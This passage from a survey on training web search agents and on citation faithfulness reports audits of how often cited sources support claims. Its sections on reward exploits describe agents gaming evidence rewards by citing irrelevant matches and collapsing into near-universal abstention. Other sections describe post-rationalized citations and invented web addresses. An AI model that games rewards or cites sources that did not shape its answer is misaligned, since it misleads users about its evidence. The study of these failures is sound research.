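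Counts on a subset of BrowseComp show the same pattern as these selected cases, which could mislead on their own. Out of an average of 10.1 statements per question, the agent trained only by imitation got 4.5 through all three checks. Training on outcomes lowered this to 4.0, and adding the rubric reward raised it to 5.2. The decrease is small but more informative than the increase, which is unsurprising because the rubric reward is given for passing those checks. Even the best of the three agents left about half of the statements per question without a complete chain of evidence.

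#### Ways to exploit the reward

Two of the design choices mattered a lot. Without the third check, the 4-billion-parameter agent learned to find things that fitted single statements but had nothing to do with its answer, and its BrowseComp accuracy fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. When wrong answers could also earn the rubric reward, accuracy fell to 13.3%. In a group with few correct attempts, a wrong attempt with some evidence can earn an above-average reward, and training then reinforces it.

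The judge looks at no more than 20 cited addresses, so an agent can't raise its reward by citing hundreds of pages. But the judge checks each statement against the text of all the cited pages together. The reward therefore encourages an agent to collect and cite evidence, but an answer with its links attached to the wrong sentences would get the same reward as one with every link in the right place.

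The judge seems fairly reliable. Human reviewers agreed with 95.1% of the 164 decisions about support that they checked. However, those decisions covered only ten runs, all by an agent that had not yet trained against the judge.

### A reward for declining to answer

The guess in the invented example was lucky, but most guesses on hard questions are wrong. Like the test scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticize, an outcome reward still encourages guessing because it gives no credit for "I don't know".

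Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tried rewarding models for declining to answer, most simply with a fixed amount. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from scratch with a reward of just 0.05 for declining, it ended up declining 99.9% of the questions.

The advantage formula may explain why such a small reward had such a large effect. If three of four attempts are wrong and the fourth abstains for 0.05, the abstention gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a correct answer worth 1 would get, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the reward. Early in training, when most attempts fail, abstaining is therefore an easy way to score above the group's average.

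Their own method sets the reward separately for each question $q$:

$$r(q) = 1 - p^{\gamma} - P$$

Here $p$ is the share of attempts that an earlier version of the model got right, with a minimum of 0.05. The "courage" factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values make abstaining less attractive. $P$ is a correction that lowers the reward when the model has been abstaining more than expected and raises it when it has been abstaining less.

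With $\gamma = 0.2$ and no correction, the reward for abstaining is 0.45 on a question the model gets right 5% of the time, while the expected reward for answering is 0.05. At a success rate of 80%, the reward for abstaining is only 0.04. The two options are about equal at a success rate of 25%.

The table gives averages over three sets of multi-step questions. The models were first trained to imitate 5,000 runs by a stronger model. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

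| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for most purposes ($\gamma = 0$) | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Set per question, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

Wrong answers fell, by subtraction, from about 44% of all questions to about 28%, while accuracy fell by 2.3 points. That looks like a good tradeoff, and a better one than under the fixed reward, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Zhang, Fan and colleagues combine accuracy and precision using their harmonic mean, which rose by only 2.9 points, from 55.6% to 58.5%.

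#### Paying for coverage, charging for excess

The same training includes a reward for citations. The agent lists the passages that support its answer, and a model judge scores their coverage, meaning how much of the evidence needed for the answer they contain. An agent could get full coverage by citing everything it had retrieved, so the judge also gives a redundancy score of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for irrelevant citations. The advantage is

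$$A = 2\,W(R) + 3\,W(R_{\text{cov}}) - W(R_{\text{red}})$$

where $R$ is the reward for answering or abstaining, $R_{\text{cov}}$ is coverage, $R_{\text{red}}$ is redundancy, and $W$ rescales each score within the group in the same way as the GRPO formula.

The redundancy penalty has a third of the weight of coverage. If only one of four attempts covers the evidence, and it does so by citing everything, it gains 5.20 from coverage and loses 1.73 for redundancy, so citing everything still comes out well ahead. The penalty works better when another attempt reaches the same coverage with fewer citations, because then only the redundancy scores differ. The paper's main comparisons vary the training data and the reward for abstaining, so they can't measure how much the penalty contributes.

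This formula also penalizes a correct answer without evidence more than *Chaining the Evidence* does. Suppose two of four attempts are correct and two are wrong, and in each pair one attempt has full evidence coverage and the other has none. If redundancy is equal across all four, the advantages are +5 for the correct answer with evidence, −1 for the correct answer without it, +1 for the wrong answer with evidence, and −5 for the wrong answer without it.

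So a wrong answer with good evidence scores higher than a right answer reached by luck. *Chaining the Evidence* found that rewarding evidence in wrong answers did serious damage, while Zhang, Fan and colleagues consider this extra signal useful for teaching search. The two studies used different models, questions and search tools, so neither settles whether the reward would help in the other's setting.

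### Searching, or confirming a guess

The Search-R1 results suggest that a model can earn outcome rewards from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* examines how much finished search agents rely on memory. It reports three tests run before its set of recent questions was built.

In a first test without tools, MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right, so the figure for a single attempt would be lower.

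The researchers then gave the agents a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer from the collection it searched. The agents found only irrelevant or misleading pages. On the same four-attempt measure, every model did worse than it had with no tools.

| Model | No tools | Search, supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
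| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average of six models | 26.1% | 6.2% |

*LiveBrowseComp* treats this as a failure, arguing that a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when its search turned up nothing. That is debatable if the goal is grounding. A careful user might want an agent to drop a remembered answer when it can't find a source, but would not want it to substitute a wrong answer from a misleading page. The scores count both as failures, so they don't show which happened more often.

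The third test traced the origin of each query. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result, and the share passed 60% later in the runs. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

The figures for unused evidence are more worrying. Guessing an answer and then searching for it is a sensible way to tackle a question made of vague clues, and a person with a good memory would do the same. It becomes a problem when the agent has no useful memory or ignores results that contradict its guess.

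Models can't rely on memory for the recent questions in *LiveBrowseComp*, and their scores with search fell as a result. Eleven models scored between 51 and 77% on BrowseComp but between 28 and 43% on the new set. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions are probably not just harder to research. The models' ranking also changed. GLM 5.1 fell from 68.0% to 33.9%, while DeepSeek v3.2, the weakest on BrowseComp at 51.4%, scored 37.6%. On *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a separate set of 800 questions about new facts, leading models also scored below 50% with web tools, and below 11% without them.

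None of this shows that reinforcement learning caused the habit. These are finished models with different and mostly undisclosed training, and nobody compared them with versions trained without search. An outcome reward would probably encourage the habit, since confirming a remembered answer is quicker than finding a new one and earns the same reward. Training on questions about recent facts would remove that shortcut without changing the reward.

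### How much of the behavior comes from the interface?

An agent's habits may depend on the particular commands it used in training. This is hard to test because researchers who build a new interface usually change the training data and the reward too.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BrowserAgent*, gave a model a browser it could use as a person does, by clicking, scrolling, typing, switching tabs and going back. They compared it with Search-R1, whose only tool is a search command. Both systems use Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters but differ in almost every other respect.

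| | Search-R1 | BrowserAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Search | Click, scroll, type, change tab and others |
| Source | Passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia | Whole pages from a 2022 copy |
| Context | Everything so far | The current page, past actions and the agent's notes |
| Demonstrations | None | About 5,300, by GPT-4.1 |
| Further training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation of its own successful runs |

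BrowserAgent, which started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen, averaged 40.7% exact matches on six question sets. Yu and colleagues compare this with 34.8% for the Search-R1 model that also started from an instruction-tuned version. The Search-R1 model that started from the base version averaged 39.7%, only one point below BrowserAgent.

Their further experiments partly show where the score comes from. Before training, the model scored 12.4% in this browser. Imitating GPT-4.1 raised that to 39.4%, and imitating its own successes added the last 1.3 points. On smaller samples, removing the notes lowered the average from 39.2% to 34.8%, and cutting the limit from 30 steps to six lowered it to 34.2%. They didn't train a version with a plain search command on the same demonstrations, so it is unknown how much clicking and scrolling contributed.

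BrowserAgent's second stage is close to an outcome reward, but it also favors long attempts over quick guesses. For each question that the model got right in only some of four attempts, Yu and colleagues kept the correct attempt with the most steps, though a long attempt isn't necessarily well supported.

#### Commands that persist after training

A model can keep using commands from its training when they are no longer available. In *In harmony with gpt-oss*, Mavrin (2026) examined published logs of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b working on programming tasks and found 860 calls to `apply_patch`, a command the harness didn't provide. The command is part of OpenAI's own coding software, and Mavrin concluded that the model had learned it in training.

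To find other such commands, Mavrin gave the smaller gpt-oss-20b pieces of reasoning from the logs, with no tools defined, and recorded what it tried to call. It tried to run a shell command in 4.8% of cases and to list a folder in 3.4%, each time under a specific name. When he asked it to list its tools, it produced over 170 names, most of which it never used, so he trusted its calls more than its descriptions of its tools.

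He then built a harness with the commands the model seemed inclined to use. With this harness, gpt-oss-20b solved 60.4% of the real programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, close to OpenAI's published 60.7%. The larger model had scored only 26% on the public leaderboard with a generic harness, compared with its published score of 62.4%.

The undefined calls are good evidence of a learned habit. The scores are weaker evidence of how much that habit hurts performance, because Mavrin changed the message format as well as the commands, and the leaderboard figure belongs to a different model. His tests also cover only programming and mathematics. If search agents have similar habits, comparisons that test a model in several interfaces without training it on them partly measure how closely each interface resembles the model's earlier training.

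#### A closer test, on a search agent

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-1*, trained gpt-oss-20b itself to search. Their agent doesn't answer questions. It returns up to 30 documents for another model to use, and its main score is recall, the share of relevant documents that it returns. (This is different from citation recall, and the tests don't measure whether a citation supports a claim.)

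The harness does much of the record-keeping. It stores every document found and removes duplicates. It lists names and dates that occur in several documents, and starts the agent's selection of documents with the eight best results from the first successful search. The agent decides what to search for, which documents to keep and how important each one is. It can also write a claim and have a judge model check it against stored documents.

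One experiment kept this interface fixed but removed the small bonus that the reward normally includes for using different tools. Without the bonus, the agent increasingly ran many searches at once and largely stopped selecting and checking. The average number of different tools it used fell from about six to 3.5, and recall leveled off at about 0.53. With the bonus, it used about 4.3 tools and recall reached about 0.60. The agent had the same checking command in both runs, so offering a command is not enough to make an agent learn to use it. Each version was run only once, and the bonus rewards variety whether or not the extra command is useful.

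A second experiment kept the trained agent fixed and switched off parts of the harness, on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions.

| Part switched off | Recall of documents with the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.667 |
| Importance labels | 0.614 |
| Starting selection | 0.624 |
| List of shared names and dates | 0.631 |
| Checking claims | 0.641 |
| Every part | 0.624 |

Most of the changes lowered recall, but only by the equivalent of about three to five questions. Switching off everything did less harm on this measure than switching off the importance labels alone, which suggests that chance explains much of the differences. Recall of all relevant documents fell more clearly, from 0.584 to 0.513 with everything off.

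Jiang and colleagues also looked at questions that the agent failed only after a part of its harness was removed. On those questions it searched more, but read documents and checked claims much less often. They describe this as a return to wide, shallow searching. This behavior fits the idea that the agent had learned to depend on the harness, but the parts also supply useful information, and any agent might do worse without them.

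They argue that what the agent learned carries over to new subjects, because its lead over one other agent, Context-1, was larger on four tests it had not trained for (17.0 points) than on four related to its training (7.9 points). In their results, its lead over the best open agent of similar size on each test was about 8.4 points on the related tests and 4.3 on the new ones. The skill seems to transfer, but the advantage is smaller on new subjects, as one would expect.

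Jiang and colleagues report that the harness alone raises a given language model's recall by four points. The untrained gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.262 over the eight tests, and the finished agent averaged 0.730. If four points is a fair guide, most of that gain came from the demonstrations, the reward and practice with this particular interface rather than from the harness alone.

To test whether agents learn habits tied to their commands, a researcher could train two copies of one model with the same questions and reward, each on a different interface, and then test both copies on both interfaces. If agents learn such habits, each copy should do best with the interface it trained on, whereas if one interface is simply better, both copies should do better with it.

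## How a statement is tied to its source

After an agent finds evidence, it has to link the statements in its answer to the pages they came from. Developers have built several mechanisms for this, which differ in how much of the citation the model writes itself and in what a program checks before a reader sees it.

| Mechanism | What the model writes | What software can check | Error this rules out | Error that remains |
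|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced quote | A claim, a page title and a quote | Each token of the quote, against the retrieved text | Misquoting | A genuine quote that doesn't support the claim |
| Page and line marker | A source number and a line range | Whether that source and those lines exist | Citing a page the agent never received | Pointing to the wrong page or lines |
| Returned passage | An answer, with references in the provider's format | The passage's position in the document | Misquoting | A genuine passage that doesn't support the claim |
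| Typed web address | The whole address | Whether the link loads | Dead links, if the software removes them | A live link to the wrong page |
| Citation added afterwards | An answer without citations | Whether a retrieved page matches each statement | Invented sources, if the software can choose only from retrieved pages | A page that resembles the claim but doesn't support it |

### One claim in three formats

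Suppose line 40 of an invented page, "A History of Elm Bridge", reads: "After two years of delays, the Elm Bridge opened to traffic on 3 May 1931." An agent wants to cite it for the year the bridge opened. As an enforced quote, in the syntax of DeepMind's GopherCite, the result is one string:

```
%<It opened in 1931.>%(A History of Elm Bridge)%[the Elm Bridge opened to traffic on 3 May 1931]%
```

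With a page and line marker, the model writes only a pointer. (The curly brackets and bars stand in for rare characters that a program can recognize.)

```
The bridge opened in 1931. {cite | turn2file0 | L40}
```

A service that returns passages gives the developer a record like this one:

```
Text:      The bridge opened in 1931.
Document:  A History of Elm Bridge
Position:  characters 2310 to 2355
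Passage:   the Elm Bridge opened to traffic on 3 May 1931
```

If the model had written 1913, all three citations would still pass their checks, because the quote, the line and the passage are genuine. A reader would notice the mistake more easily in the first and third formats, which show the correct date beside the wrong one.

### Enforcing a quote token by token

GopherCite dates from March 2022, three months after WebGPT. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a model with 280 billion parameters that answers from search results but doesn't browse. The harness sends the user's question to Google and puts text from the results into the model's context.

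WebGPT's harness checked a quote after the model had written it. GopherCite's harness acts while the model is writing:

1. During the claim, the model can produce any token.
2. After the claim, it has to give the exact title of a page in the context.
3. After the title, it has to start a quote.
4. Inside the quote, it can produce only tokens that continue a passage in the retrieved text, or end the quote.
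5. After the quote, it can produce any token again.

For tokens that continue the quote, the fourth step changes the model's probabilities $\pi$ to

$$\pi'(v \mid c, s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(v \mid c, s) & \text{if } s \text{ followed by } v \text{ occurs in } D \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $v$ is a possible next token, $c$ is the context, $s$ is the quote so far and $D$ is the retrieved text. The harness then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the quote so far is "opened to traffic on 3 May" and those words occur only once, the model can continue only with "1931", even if it had given "1913" a higher probability. But the claim comes before the quote, so the rule can't correct a wrong year there.

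Without enforcement, the model copied about 75% of its quotes exactly after a short round of training on rated examples. Menick and colleagues' enforcement was a prototype that didn't catch everything, so during reinforcement learning they also penalized wrong titles and quotes that were inexact, empty or very short.

A quote can be exact and still not support the answer. When asked for the day the pubs ran dry in a poem called "9-3", GopherCite answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted four lines of the poem, none of which contains a date. Raters marked the answer plausible but unsupported.

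In the main result, raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions, and for 67% of 121 ELI5 questions. Reference answers and passages chosen by people scored 83.5% on the Natural Questions set. When GopherCite declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions with the lowest scores from its reward model, its results on the rest rose to about 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5.

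Enforcing the quoting rule contributed little to these scores by itself. The original language model, given a few examples and the same rule but no further training, scored 20.7% on the ELI5 questions. Most of the improvement came from training on rated answers and from using a reward model to pick the best of many attempts. Supported answers were also not always true. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative.

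The format also excludes some true claims. GopherCite supports each answer with a single quote, and Menick and colleagues point out that no short quote could establish the claim "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Supporting it would take a list of every president's occupations.

### Pointing to a source instead of copying it

OpenAI's developer guide *Citation Formatting* recommends markers like the second example above. The harness numbers each source as it adds it to the context, so "turn2file0" is the first file from the third tool call. It can also number the lines. The model puts the marker after the statement, and a program turns it into a link or a highlighted passage. The browser tool for OpenAI's gpt-oss models works similarly, with a marker that holds a page number and a line range.

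Since the model never types the source's title, address or wording, it can't get them wrong. It can still write a source number that doesn't exist, and the harness has to look up each number to catch this. OpenAI's example parser checks only the marker's form, so it would accept a reference to line 5,000 of a 900-line page. OpenAI also suggests instructing the model never to invent source numbers or line ranges, which may make the error rarer but doesn't rule it out.

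The developer has to decide how precisely the model should cite its sources. If the model cites a whole document, the reader has to find the passage. A line range shows exactly where the passage is, but is harder for the model to get right. For most systems, OpenAI recommends something in between, where the model cites a numbered block of text, such as one paragraph of a contract.

OpenAI also warns that unfamiliar citation formats cause more errors, especially when the model is doing little reasoning or the task is complex. The guide has no figures on this, but the warning fits Mavrin's finding that gpt-oss kept trying to use commands from its training.

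Markers can also fail visibly. In *Unexpected citations from native web search calls*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users of GPT-5.2 reported fragments of raw markers in the middle of sentences. A reply said that no change to the prompt was known to fix this, and advised them to build their links from the citation data that the service returns separately.

### Returning the passage

That separate citation data varies between providers. According to Onweller and colleagues, Anthropic's Citations feature returns references with character positions in the source documents. A program can use these positions to copy the passage directly from the document, so the wording can't change. *Render Claude Citations* (Willison, 2025) presents a small tool that displays each answer from Anthropic's Claude models with the cited passages as block quotes, so a reader can compare claim and evidence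 without opening the source.

Each citation in OpenAI's web search gives the page's address and title, and the start and end positions of the text it's attached to in the answer. It doesn't mark a passage in the source, so the reader has to find the evidence on the page. The address comes from the search results, so it doesn't show that the agent opened the page. In the PayPal example, the agent linked to an article it had never opened.

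SearchOS, the multi-agent system that fills in tables, goes further by storing the evidence before any writing starts. Zhang and colleagues designed the store to keep conflicting values and flag the conflict, so a value from a later page doesn't overwrite an earlier one. The writing agent has to supply a list of stored evidence with every section of the report, but a single list for the whole section can't ensure that each sentence matches an item on it.

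### Addresses typed by the model

In many reports with citations, the model generates each web address itself, one token at a time like any other text, so it can alter a character or make up the whole address. The harness could prevent this by comparing every address with a list of the pages it has retrieved. Loading each link afterwards, as Onweller and colleagues do, detects a dead address but not a live one that the agent never visited.

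A typed link also leaves it unclear which statements it covers. If a passage ends with a link, Onweller and colleagues' parser assigns that link to every uncited sentence in the passage. Suppose a model writes four sentences and adds a link that supports only the last one. The parser produces four pairs of claims and sources, and only 25% of them pass the support test. It would be just as reasonable to assign the link to the last sentence alone, which would produce three uncited claims and one supported pair, raising the share of supported pairs to 100%.

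### Citing while writing, or afterwards

A system can also write the whole answer first and look for sources later. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) covers an early example, RARR, which searches for evidence, compares it with the text, and edits unsupported statements while keeping as much of the original as possible. RARR works on text from any language model, and the developer doesn't need access to the model's internals.

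According to *C$^2$-Cite* (2026), citing while writing depends on the model following the citation format precisely, and citing afterwards takes extra computation.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on four datasets, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for nearly every method. It scores citations against a reference list of correct ones, so its measures differ from the citation recall and precision that Liu and colleagues defined. "Coverage" is the share of the listed citations that appear in the response. "Correctness" is the harmonic mean of the share of the response's citations that are on the list and the share of the list's citations that the system found. The table shows the results for basic systems with retrieval.

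| Dataset | Correctness, while writing | Correctness, afterwards | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% |

Citing after writing gave higher coverage than citing while writing on all four datasets and lower correctness on three, although the differences on REASONS were only about a point. On FEVER, the trade-off was larger with more elaborate methods. One that cited while writing reached 93.7% correctness but only 27.2% coverage, while one that cited afterwards reached 76.6% correctness and 74.4% coverage.

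This pattern makes sense because a second pass can look for evidence for every part of the complete draft, whereas a model that cites as it writes has only the text so far. But a pass that tries to find a source for everything may also accept passages that resemble a statement without supporting it.

Human reviewers found that the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of responses when models added citations afterwards, compared with 69% when they cited while writing. Each average covers a different set of methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision matters most.

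The exact figures deserve some caution. The paper defines coverage and recall in almost the same words, yet reports 62.0% for one and 27.7% for the other when citations are added afterwards on ALCE. The highest correctness on ALCE, 88.1%, came from a version with no retrieval, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that retrieval is the main source of good citations. The published prompt for that version also combines the requests for an answer and citations in a single instruction, so it doesn't clearly separate writing from citing.

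In a similar comparison in GopherCite's tests, the untrained model scored 20.7% when it wrote its own enforced quotes and 42.1% when it wrote only the claim and a program then chose the most similar passage. The second version also drew eight answers and used the similarity scores to select one, which may account for part of the gain. Still, the result suggests that a model that hasn't learned to quote may do better if a program finds the evidence.

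### The source that supports a claim, and the source the model used

Suppose a model learned in training that the Elm Bridge opened in 1931. It writes the year from memory, finds the history page in its context and cites line 40. The page supports the claim, but the model would have written the same year without it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions:

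- The document is one that the system retrieved.
- It supports the statement.
- It had a causal influence on the statement.

A reader who opens the history page can confirm the year either way, so support may be all that matters when checking a single fact. The difference matters more when the reader can't easily judge the evidence, and Wallat and colleagues give law and medicine as examples. A model that already has an answer may also pick only sources that agree with it, and the citations then give the false impression that the answer came from weighing the evidence.

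None of the formats in this section guarantees the third condition. GopherCite's format even puts the answer before the evidence. With $q$ for the question and $c$ for the retrieved documents, the model's probability of an answer $a$ with evidence $e$ is

$$P(a, e \mid q, c) = P(a \mid q, c)\, P(e \mid a, q, c)$$

The model chooses the quote after writing the answer, so the quoting cannot have influenced the answer, although the page may have, because it was already in the context. Menick and colleagues state that they do not try to guarantee that a quote reflects the reason for the claim. The connection is even weaker when a separate search adds citations to a finished answer, and Wallat and colleagues regard such citations as unfaithful by design.

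#### Planting words in other documents

If a citation is faithful, Wallat and colleagues argue, adding an irrelevant document shouldn't change it as long as the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to give cited answers from retrieved documents:

1. The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five Wikipedia passages, and cited them.
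2. The researchers took a cited phrase from each answer, usually only two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. They added the phrase to the end of another document, without any facts to support the original claim.
4. The model answered again, and they counted how often it cited the altered document for that phrase.

The phrase appeared again in 63 to 70% of the new answers. When the researchers had planted it in a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

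This is good evidence that matching words can attract a citation, at least when the document is on a related subject. The 57% figure describes documents that the researchers had altered to attract citations, so it doesn't show that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful, although the paper's abstract presents it that way.

The test also doesn't establish that the answers came from memory. The model could have taken the answer from the right passage and then carelessly cited the planted document as well. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the extra text didn't change how the model reached its answer, and that checking this would require examining its internal states. Their procedure also had the model write an answer without citations before writing one with them, which may have made it more likely to match sources to a finished text. They tested only one model.

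#### Changing the evidence

A more direct test would change the relevant fact in the stored page. If 1931 became 1934 and the agent then answered 1934, the page must have influenced the answer. If the agent still answered 1931 and cited the altered page, the year came from somewhere else. Wallat and colleagues list this kind of change among their conditions for a faithful citation, but they didn't run the experiment. Other methods trace a statement to its sources through a model's attention or other internal signals. *C$^2$-Cite* says these methods give fine-grained detail, but high attention to a passage doesn't prove that the answer depended on it.

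The later *LiveBrowseComp* experiment came closer to a causal test by removing the supporting documents. The agents did worse than they had from memory alone, so the retrieved pages clearly affected their answers. But the experiment didn't cover citations, so it can't show how often an agent cites a page for something it would have written anyway.

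## How often cited sources support the claims attached to them

Researchers measure support by opening the cited pages and comparing them with the answers. Between 24% and 94% of citations support the claims attached to them, depending on the study and the system. Some of that range reflects real differences between systems, and some comes from how each study counts supported citations.

### Early audits

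In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines and paid 34 people to check the answers against the cited pages. On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (citation precision).

| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
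| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat often gave no citations at all, which pulls the average recall down. The other three engines average 65%.

The engines that people found more useful had less precise citations. The correlation was −0.96, but this is thin evidence because it comes from only four engines. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains it, since copied text nearly always matches its source but may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, which were accurately cited but of little use as an answer.

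Recall also depended on the type of question. It averaged 63.4% for questions with a short answer on Wikipedia and 44.3% for essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, probably because few pages answer an essay question directly.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools on news, as Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* described in March 2025. The testers gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

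The tools were bad at declining to answer when they didn't know, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. Some invented links, and some cited syndicated or copied versions of the article. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee accurate citation. The test measured whether a tool could identify where a passage came from, so its results aren't comparable with measures of how often sources support claims. For example, a syndicated copy was a wrong answer in this test, even though it would support a claim as well as the original.

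### Invented web addresses

To find out how often models invent links, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the addresses that ten systems had cited in answers to a set of research questions:

1. A program requests each address. If it gets an error or no connection, it counts the address as dead. The exception is the "403" error, which usually means that the site is blocking automated visitors.
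2. The program looks up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.
3. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed and the link is merely stale. If not, Rao and colleagues count the address as invented.

Between 5 and 18% of the addresses were dead, and 3 to 13% had never been archived. The table shows five of the ten systems.

| System | Addresses | Dead | Dead and never archived |
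|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than ordinary models with search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. But they tested only two such agents, and Google's supplied nearly three quarters of the addresses, so the result mostly reflects that product. OpenAI's agent invented addresses at a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models. Rao and colleagues suspect that a model writing a long report may blend the addresses of several retrieved pages into a plausible one, but they couldn't check this from outside the systems.

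They also describe their estimates as lower bounds, which is hard to accept because the true rate could be lower than 3 to 13%. They acknowledge in a footnote that the method counts an address as invented if the archive never copied the page, even if the page existed. The answers also came from an existing collection, so some pages may have disappeared between the writing and the check.

A second test covered 168,021 links that three newer models gave when answering experts' questions in 32 fields. Of these, 8.2% were dead, and the share ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. It varied more by field for some models than for others. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare.

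#### Correcting the links

Dead links are easy to detect automatically, so a model can fix them before a reader sees the answer. Rao and colleagues wrote a program, urlhealth, that labels a link as live, dead but archived, probably invented, or unknown. They let three models call it on 435 of the experts' questions and replace any links that failed. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

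The real rates are probably somewhat higher, because 10 to 20% of the addresses were labeled "unknown", often when a site blocked the program or charged for access. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If the same share applies to GPT-5.1, which had 19.7% unknown, about another 2% of its links were dead.

The model also has to act on the program's results. In an earlier trial, GPT-5 nano called the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of the model's final links still failed.

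A model could pass this check by swapping a dead link for any live page. Rao and colleagues didn't test whether the replacement pages supported the claims.

### Working links without support

In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues had 14 models search the web and write cited reports, then split the reports into pairs of one sentence and one link. A program tested each link, and a model judged whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. A sentence failed if the page contradicted it, didn't mention the fact, or left the matter uncertain.

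| Model | Queries with a cited report | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
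| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

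For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported the claims attached to them only 39 to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A reader who clicks a link will usually reach a page on the right subject, and may take that as a sign that the claim is sound. The three open models often failed to produce a cited report.

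Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

Onweller and colleagues also see a trade-off between the number of citations and their quality, because OpenAI's models cited the most and had support rates of only 39 to 59%. The evidence for this is weak, since three of Anthropic's five models fell within the same range and only two scored above it, and companies differ in many ways besides how much their models cite.

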